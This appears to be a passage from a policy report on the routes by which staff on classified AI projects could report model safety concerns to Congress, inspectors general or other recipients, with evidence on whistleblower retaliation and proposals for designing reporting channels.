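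Members of Congress also can't easily tell the public. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in Congress, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. But a chamber can punish its own members, and officials may stop briefing someone who talks. The Senate also has a procedure for releasing a secret over the president's objection, but it requires a vote of the full Senate, which few senators would want to force over a disputed test result.

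Members of Congress can still act without revealing anything. A committee can question the project director in a closed hearing, and a single senator can delay the confirmation of nominees until the Pentagon provides documents. The chair usually decides on hearings and subpoenas, so control of the committee matters a great deal. CBS News' *Top Oversight Democrat sends letters to 12 people close to Trump* reports that Representative Robert Garcia, the likely chair of the House Oversight Committee in the next Congress, is already preparing investigations. A complaint that stalled under one majority may get a hearing under the next, though the engineer's model might be a year old by then.

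Congress's strongest power over a project is its control of funding. To pass a law that halts a project, opponents need both chambers and probably enough votes to override a veto. But if the project needs new money each year, either chamber can refuse to provide it. Congress can also attach conditions to the money. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 withheld a quarter of the Defense Secretary's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over unedited video of the boat strikes. A similar clause could withhold money for the next stage of training until the committees had seen the engineer's logs and the results of an independent repeat of the tests.

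Even senior members of Congress can't always stop a program by withholding money. In 2004 Rockefeller told the Senate that a classified program, which he did not name, was "totally unjustified." Press reports identified it as a stealth satellite. His committee had voted to end it, but other committees kept it going. Withholding money would have even less effect on a project if the AI company paid for the training and charged the government only for using the model.

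### Who could block each route

| Route | Who receives the report | Who could block it | What the recipient can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general for AI | Investigators, then the intelligence committees | The Director or department head, by halting the inquiry or withholding guidance; the president, by firing the inspector general or claiming privilege | Access to records, but no pause |
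| AI safety institute | CAISI's evaluators, then the commerce secretary or the White House | Project leadership, by keeping evaluators off the access list; the commerce secretary or the White House, by ignoring the result | Nothing |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | For the safety report, whoever another law allows; for a retaliation claim, the Labor Department and then a court | The government, by suspending a clearance or claiming the state secrets privilege | Reinstatement and pay, but no change to the project |
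| Dissent process and board | A panel, then the board | The project director, by choosing the panel; the president, by replacing board members | A refusal to approve the next stage |

Whether a report can get past the project's leaders depends largely on how high up the support for the project goes. If the project director is a company manager who wants to meet a deadline, and nobody in government has a strong view, all four routes have a reasonable chance. The manager can't fire an inspector general or withhold guidance. The agency paying for the model has good reason to want accurate test results, so it may let CAISI in once it hears of the problem. The threat of a lawsuit is also most useful in this case, because a company can be made to pay.

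A department's own inspector general is less reliable if the department head's career depends on the project's success. The Defense Secretary, for example, could stop the Pentagon's inspector general from looking at the logs. An engineer whose work counts as an intelligence activity could instead go to the intelligence community's inspector general, who answers to a different official. CAISI might also help, since it could take the result to the White House. The president may not know about the problem and can overrule the department head.

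If the president backs the project and already knows about the logs, every recipient in the executive branch works for someone who has made up their mind. The president can fire the inspector general, the commerce secretary and probably the board. The route could still work if an honest official has the courage, and a few days, to send a finding to Congress before leaving. The lawsuit also gets weaker, because the president's officials control clearances and can claim the state secrets privilege.

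A president can have legitimate reasons to back a project despite an engineer's safety concerns. The president, unlike the engineer, is elected, and may know something about a rival state that makes the risk worth taking. But the president should not be able to take that risk for the country while keeping the evidence from everyone in Congress. The case for an outside recipient depends much more on this limit than on the engineer being right.

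### Changing the law

The most useful change is to treat the inspector general's silence as permission to go to Congress. Most of this is already in the Senate bill that would require the inspector general to issue security guidance within seven days. Congress could add that a complainant who receives no guidance by then may meet cleared committee staff in a secure room in the Capitol. It could also bar officials from halting inquiries into their own conduct or projects they approved, and give that decision to someone else. A rule against appointing an inspector general who recently worked for the Director would help with trust.

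If the Defense Secretary halts an inquiry on security grounds, the project should also have to preserve the evidence. The law could require it to keep the logs and the current version of the model, and could require notice to the committees within a day instead of a month or two. The Secretary could still protect an operation, and investigators could resume once the danger had passed.

CAISI would need permanent places on the access list that project leaders could not withdraw during a dispute. It would also need a duty to send serious warnings to the White House and the intelligence committees at the same time. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would have to cover clearances explicitly. Congress could combine the board's voting rule with a requirement that any dissent by two or more members go to the committees with the panel's report.

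Congress could also give each member of the Gang of Eight a cleared technical adviser who could attend briefings. That would have helped Rockefeller, and Congress could do it without anyone's permission, except perhaps the president's for access to the most restricted programs. Letting the senior minority member of each intelligence committee demand test records would also help, since the majority will often belong to the president's party.

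Some obstacles would remain after all this. Congress can't abolish executive privilege by statute, though it can refuse to pay for a project until it sees the records. It can't make a president obey the notice rule, and Reyes's ruling suggests that courts may do little if a president ignores it. If the president wants the project to continue and the majority in both chambers agrees after seeing the logs, the training will go ahead even though the engineer's report got past the project's leaders.

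## Whether staff would report and recipients would act

All of this assumes that the engineer comes forward and that somebody acts on the logs, and neither is certain. An engineer who comes forward could lose a well-paid job, a clearance and the goodwill of colleagues, possibly over a complaint that nobody reads. There is little evidence on how people weigh these risks, especially in classified work.

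### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) looks for patterns in cases from 1978 to 2020. Beri and Baker drew the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, then spent 90 minutes to three hours researching each one. A fifth of the cases came from intelligence, the most common industry, and the NSA appears three times. This makes the sample more relevant to the engineer than most research on whistleblowing.

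At least 13 of the 30 people (43 percent) feared retaliation, and at least 12 (40 percent) doubted that anyone would act on their report. The true shares are probably higher, because the sources often lacked this information. In the cases with clear evidence, 13 of 18 feared retaliation and 12 of 17 doubted that anyone would act. Doubt therefore seems to have been about as common as fear, though lawmakers have paid more attention to fear. Double back pay under S.1792 would do little for someone who expects the report to be ignored.

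The fear was reasonable, since between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation and between 20 and 30 percent unfairly lost their jobs. At least four received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of about half, although it helped those of at least 17 percent. Only four people (13 percent) sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it.

These figures describe people who came forward, succeeded and became well known. Everyone in the sample who feared retaliation reported anyway, so the study can't show how many others kept quiet. Suppose 100 people notice a danger and 60 of them fear retaliation. If 10 of those 60 report, along with 20 of the 40 who aren't afraid, only a third of those who report are afraid. A researcher who studied only those 30 would badly underestimate how much fear deters reporting.

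The bias could work the other way for retaliation, since a dismissal or a death threat helps make a case famous. Beri and Baker acknowledge these problems and think the choice of famous cases partly explains why so few people sought anonymity. The sample is also small, so even if the lists were representative, a finding of 60 percent from 30 cases would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way.

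### Losing a clearance

Cleared staff have an extra reason to fear reporting, because an official who can't fire them may still be able to start proceedings against their clearance. The Defense Department inspector general's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation* (2024) found that this had happened at a Navy cyber unit in Fort Meade, Maryland. A Navy official recommended revoking a man's access to classified information after he twice complained that she was abusing her discretion. Her recommendation contained inaccuracies, and investigators concluded that she had a motive to retaliate. The department's clearance office revoked his access, then restored it after reading his rebuttal.

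This is only partly encouraging for the engineer. The man got his access back, but the official had already retired, and the inspector general could only recommend that the Navy Secretary consider disciplining her. The man had also told her that she had misrepresented a mission's readiness. That complaint was the most like the engineer's, and investigators decided the law didn't protect it because he had no reasonable basis for believing it. If that had been his only complaint, the same recommendation against him probably wouldn't have counted as reprisal.

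The inspector general reached a different conclusion about a man who had reported on unidentified aerial phenomena. Redacted records released by DoD OIG (2026), which omit his name, include an August 2, 2022, complaint that officials were obstructing his access to restricted programs because of what he had reported. Twenty-seven days later, the clearance office told him it intended to revoke his access and put him on paid leave. It did so in December, but an appeals board unanimously restored his clearance on January 10, 2023.

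The Black Vault, a website that publishes government records, obtained the file. It shows that the inspector general closed the case in February 2025 without finding reprisal. Investigators concluded that the man's disclosures had played no part in the initial decision, and that a pattern of misconduct would have led officials to revoke his clearance anyway. The appeals board's decision doesn't contradict this, because the board judged whether he was a security risk, while the inspector general examined why officials had acted. One official estimated that boards overturn about a third of revocations.

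Internal messages partly support the finding. Clearance staff didn't seem to know what the man had disclosed, and one asked, "where is whistle blowing?!!!" But even if nobody meant to punish him, he went 134 days without access. When he returned, officials applied to readmit him to restricted programs, and he didn't get access immediately. A restored clearance would be of little use to the engineer without a place on the project's access list.

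A contractor's employee can also lose classified work without losing a clearance. DoD OIG investigated a complaint alleging that a government employee had told a logistics company to remove a worker from a contract after the worker made protected disclosures. An AI channel should therefore have someone outside the project review any attempt to suspend or remove a person who has recently made a report. The project could still cut off access immediately in an emergency, but would have to justify doing so within days.

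### How often complaints succeed

Between April and September 2025, the Defense Department's inspector general closed nine reprisal investigations and upheld the complaint in one, DoD OIG (2026) reported. It also closed four investigations into claims that officers had restricted service members from communicating with Congress or an inspector general, and upheld the claims in two. In one of these, a Navy captain had told a subordinate in writing to "not communicate" with "other entities" on certain matters, without explaining that this didn't apply to Congress or inspectors general. An AI project's ordinary security instructions could easily restrict staff in the same way.

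A finding in the complainant's favor doesn't guarantee action. The Army decided to take no action against the person responsible in an earlier restriction case that the inspector general had upheld. DoW OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026) lists 15 investigations for the next six months, but that total also includes cases of misconduct by senior officials, so it doesn't show whether complainants are doing better or worse.

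The FBI's record is better documented because the Government Accountability Office reviewed it in *Whistleblower Protection* (2024). Justice Department investigators closed 272 retaliation complaints from FBI staff between 2018 and 2022. In the same period, the department closed 50 cases at the later stages, where officials rule on complaints and hear appeals. Eight of the 50 ended in some kind of settlement and four led to an order to correct the retaliation, though some cases may be counted in both groups. Almost half failed to meet the basic legal requirements.

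Investigators closed an estimated 83 percent of complaints within a year, but only 21 of the 50 later cases finished that quickly, and the longest took about six and a half years. Low success rates don't prove that officials were unfair, since some complaints were probably weak and investigators thought an estimated 19 percent belonged in a separate process for equal employment cases. Still, these numbers would not reassure an engineer who looked them up before reporting.

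Complaints about clearances were rare. The FBI revoked 243 clearances from 2018 through 2022, and the Justice Department's inspector general closed four complaints of retaliatory clearance decisions from 2018 through 2023, none of which succeeded. In three, the inspector general found misconduct that would have led to the same decision anyway. The small number might mean that such retaliation is unusual, but some staff didn't know they could complain. Mandatory training didn't mention the inspector general's review, and the FBI told at least one person that the deadline for an appeal was 30 days when the law allowed 90.

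These figures cover what happened to the people who reported. They don't show whether anyone fixed the problems they reported, which is what the engineer would most want to know.

### What AI company staff know and trust

No published survey of AI company employees on this subject seems to have a known sample size. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) cites an anonymous survey in which employees didn't know of reporting channels or feared retaliation for using them, but it doesn't say how many people answered. One respondent knew of no government channel and believed that using one would have broken a confidentiality agreement. Another would have preferred a more structured route but thought that anonymously telling journalists, which would be a crime on a classified project, might be the best way to raise an urgent concern.

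The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) found a similar lack of knowledge and trust in interviews with current and former insiders. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* gives no numbers either. Like Wilson and colleagues, it quotes an employee who expected "subtle, indirect consequences" instead of dismissal. Both quote the same employee, so the two publications are not fully independent evidence.

A survey of staff at six leading AI developers, run by AIWI and Coventry University, may provide better data. It was still open in June 2026. The people who choose to answer may be more worried than their colleagues. Cleared staff will also have to be careful about what they write, so the survey will probably reveal more about commercial work than about classified work.

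AI company employees are willing to express general concerns. More than 1,200 signed a July 2026 statement asking the government to help build tools for slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). But 267 of the first 1,134 signatories kept their names private, even though senior executives had signed too. Employees would need more courage to contradict a project director about a particular model than to sign a statement their own chief executive supports.

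AIWI has collected the stories of six named and 16 anonymous whistleblowers from AI and technology companies. It found that most raised their concern internally first and usually went outside only after that had failed. Cleared staff will probably do the same, so the people running an outside channel should assume that a manager has already heard the concern and rejected it.

The companies' own policies have been mediocre. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* scored eight developers' policies on a 10-point scale, and the best three, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, each averaged just under 5. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint. According to The Information, OpenAI has since updated its policy, after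 similar steps by Anthropic. Better policies should help staff report concerns about commercial work, but not concerns that involve classified logs.

### What recipients need

Recipients need enough skilled people, and many offices don't have them. Wilson and colleagues describe a shortage of qualified technical staff in government agencies. The Justice Department's inspector general receives about 14,000 complaints of all kinds a year. Beri and Baker cite criticism of the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program, where 30 to 50 employees sift through tens of thousands of tips a year. An AI channel would receive far fewer reports, but each could take an expert several days. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* found that federal watchdogs are already doing less oversight as their staffs shrink.

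Inspectors general still examine classified AI programs. In February 2026, DoD OIG listed a joint evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was integrating Maven, but no public version exists to show how well the evaluators understood the technology. Before it opens, a channel for AI concerns should have at least two people who can rerun a model's tests themselves, so it can still act if one of them has worked on the project.

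A legal deadline helps only if someone is responsible for meeting it. Justice Department investigators must acknowledge an FBI retaliation complaint within 15 days. GAO estimates that they missed this deadline in 46 percent of the complaints they closed from 2018 through 2022. One of the two offices involved improved after making a single senior lawyer responsible for the acknowledgment letters. It met the deadline for 32 of 47 complaints opened in 2023, compared with 4 of 21 in GAO's earlier review. Nine of the 47 came from the other office after the 15 days had already passed.

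An AI channel could avoid that problem by counting deadlines from the day anyone in government first receives the report. The recipient might have two days to acknowledge the report, a week to decide whether to test the model, and a month to give an answer. If the recipient missed a deadline, the report should go automatically to a second cleared recipient. Without a rule like this, delays can last years. Investigators at the Labor Department, which would also handle claims under S.1792, spent almost four years on the case of John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower.

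Recipients also need some power over the project. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents, which suggests that pauses are practical even for companies in a race. But the companies made those decisions themselves. A recipient outside the project would need the power to require a new test and a quick decision on whether to pause.

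The engineer should also hear the result, because colleagues will probably assume the worst if a report gets no answer. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for silence here than in most investigations, because the engineer is already cleared to see the logs. The recipient could explain what the new tests found and why they did or didn't support the concern, even if it couldn't reveal how officials decided to respond.

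Good records would let recipients connect separate warnings. Wilson and colleagues describe Boeing employees who had each noticed safety hazards but didn't know about one another, which made it easier for the company to dismiss each one. Engineers on separate secret AI projects would have even less chance of finding one another.

### When experts disagree in good faith

Fraud is usually easier to establish. If an accountant finds that a company has billed the government for parts it never delivered, investigators can compare the invoices with the warehouse records. The managers may lie, but honest experts who see both sets of documents will mostly agree. The engineer and the project director have seen the same logs and still disagree, and possibly neither is dishonest or careless.

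Experts' views on AI risk can also depend on how the question is worded. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers described by Fortune, the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. Asked specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI, the typical respondent said 10 percent, even though this is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. A recipient who simply asked several experts whether the engineer's model was dangerous might learn more about how they interpreted the question than about the model.

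Rules designed to catch wrongdoing fit such disputes badly. The most common specific reason for closing complaints in the FBI cases, at an estimated 28 percent, was that the original disclosure didn't show a violation of law or anything else the rules covered. Some state lawmakers have tried to avoid this problem for AI. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments by the Institute for Law & AI, quotes a Colorado bill that would protect reports of a substantial risk "even if the developer is not out of compliance with any law".

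Financial rewards are also harder to apply. Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of any penalty, as securities regulators do. This could work well for someone who reports smuggled chips. But the engineer's report might lead to better tests but no penalty, leaving nothing to share. A large reward could also make colleagues suspect the engineer of exaggerating.

The recipient should first ask whether the finding justifies a test, which requires much less evidence than proving that the model is dangerous. Suppose a test would delay the project by a week, while discovering the fault after deployment would set it back by a year. On delay alone, the test is worthwhile if the chance that the engineer is right and the test would show it is more than about 2 percent. The harm the model might do strengthens the case for testing.

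Before the test, the engineer and the director should each write down what result they expect and what would change their mind. This would make it harder for either of them to explain away an unwelcome result. If they still disagree afterwards, the recipient should give both views and its own assessment to whoever has the authority to accept the risk.

Neither the person who reports a concern nor the director should suffer for an honest mistake. The Navy case shows that a complainant can lose protection if investigators think their belief was unreasonable, so the law should protect any technical concern that a competent colleague could take seriously. The director needs reassurance too, because project leaders who expect every report to lead to a misconduct inquiry will call their lawyers before they look at the logs.

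### How to tell whether a channel works

The number of reports is a poor measure of how well a channel works, because a quiet year could mean that the models are safe or that nobody trusts the channel. The share of reports that recipients uphold is also a poor measure. If recipients uphold nearly every report, staff might be waiting until they are certain before reporting, which would be too late for some dangers.

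AIWI asks companies to publish figures on reports, outcomes, retaliation complaints, and staff awareness and trust. Most of these figures would also suit a classified channel. An anonymous survey of cleared staff could include a question on whether they can name a lawful recipient outside the project. With 1,000 people on the access list, a random sample of 200 respondents would give a margin of error of about six percentage points.

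Auditors could also test the channel by having a volunteer submit a realistic but invented concern. One or two senior officials would know about the test, and the auditors would time how long the concern took to reach someone who could understand it. Auditors should do this rarely, since every false report takes time away from real ones.

Retaliation is harder to measure because few people report. One approach is to compare how often they lose their clearances or their places on the access list with how often similar colleagues do. Suppose 2 percent of a project's staff lose access in a normal year. If 20 people used the channel, the probability that three or more would lose access within a year by chance is less than 1 percent. Three losses wouldn't prove retaliation in any single case, but they would be a good reason to investigate all three.

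Congress should get these figures directly from the channel. Inspectors general currently give their half-yearly reports to the head of their agency, who has 30 days to send them to Congress and another 60 to publish them. The Partnership for Public Service notes that when a report comes out late, the public can't tell whether the inspector general was slow or the agency's leaders held it back.

These figures would reveal little about people who saw a danger and told nobody. The best way to learn about them is to work backwards from faults discovered by other means. Whenever a project finds a serious fault in a model, someone outside the project should ask its staff whether they had noticed it earlier, whom they had told and, if they had told no one, why.
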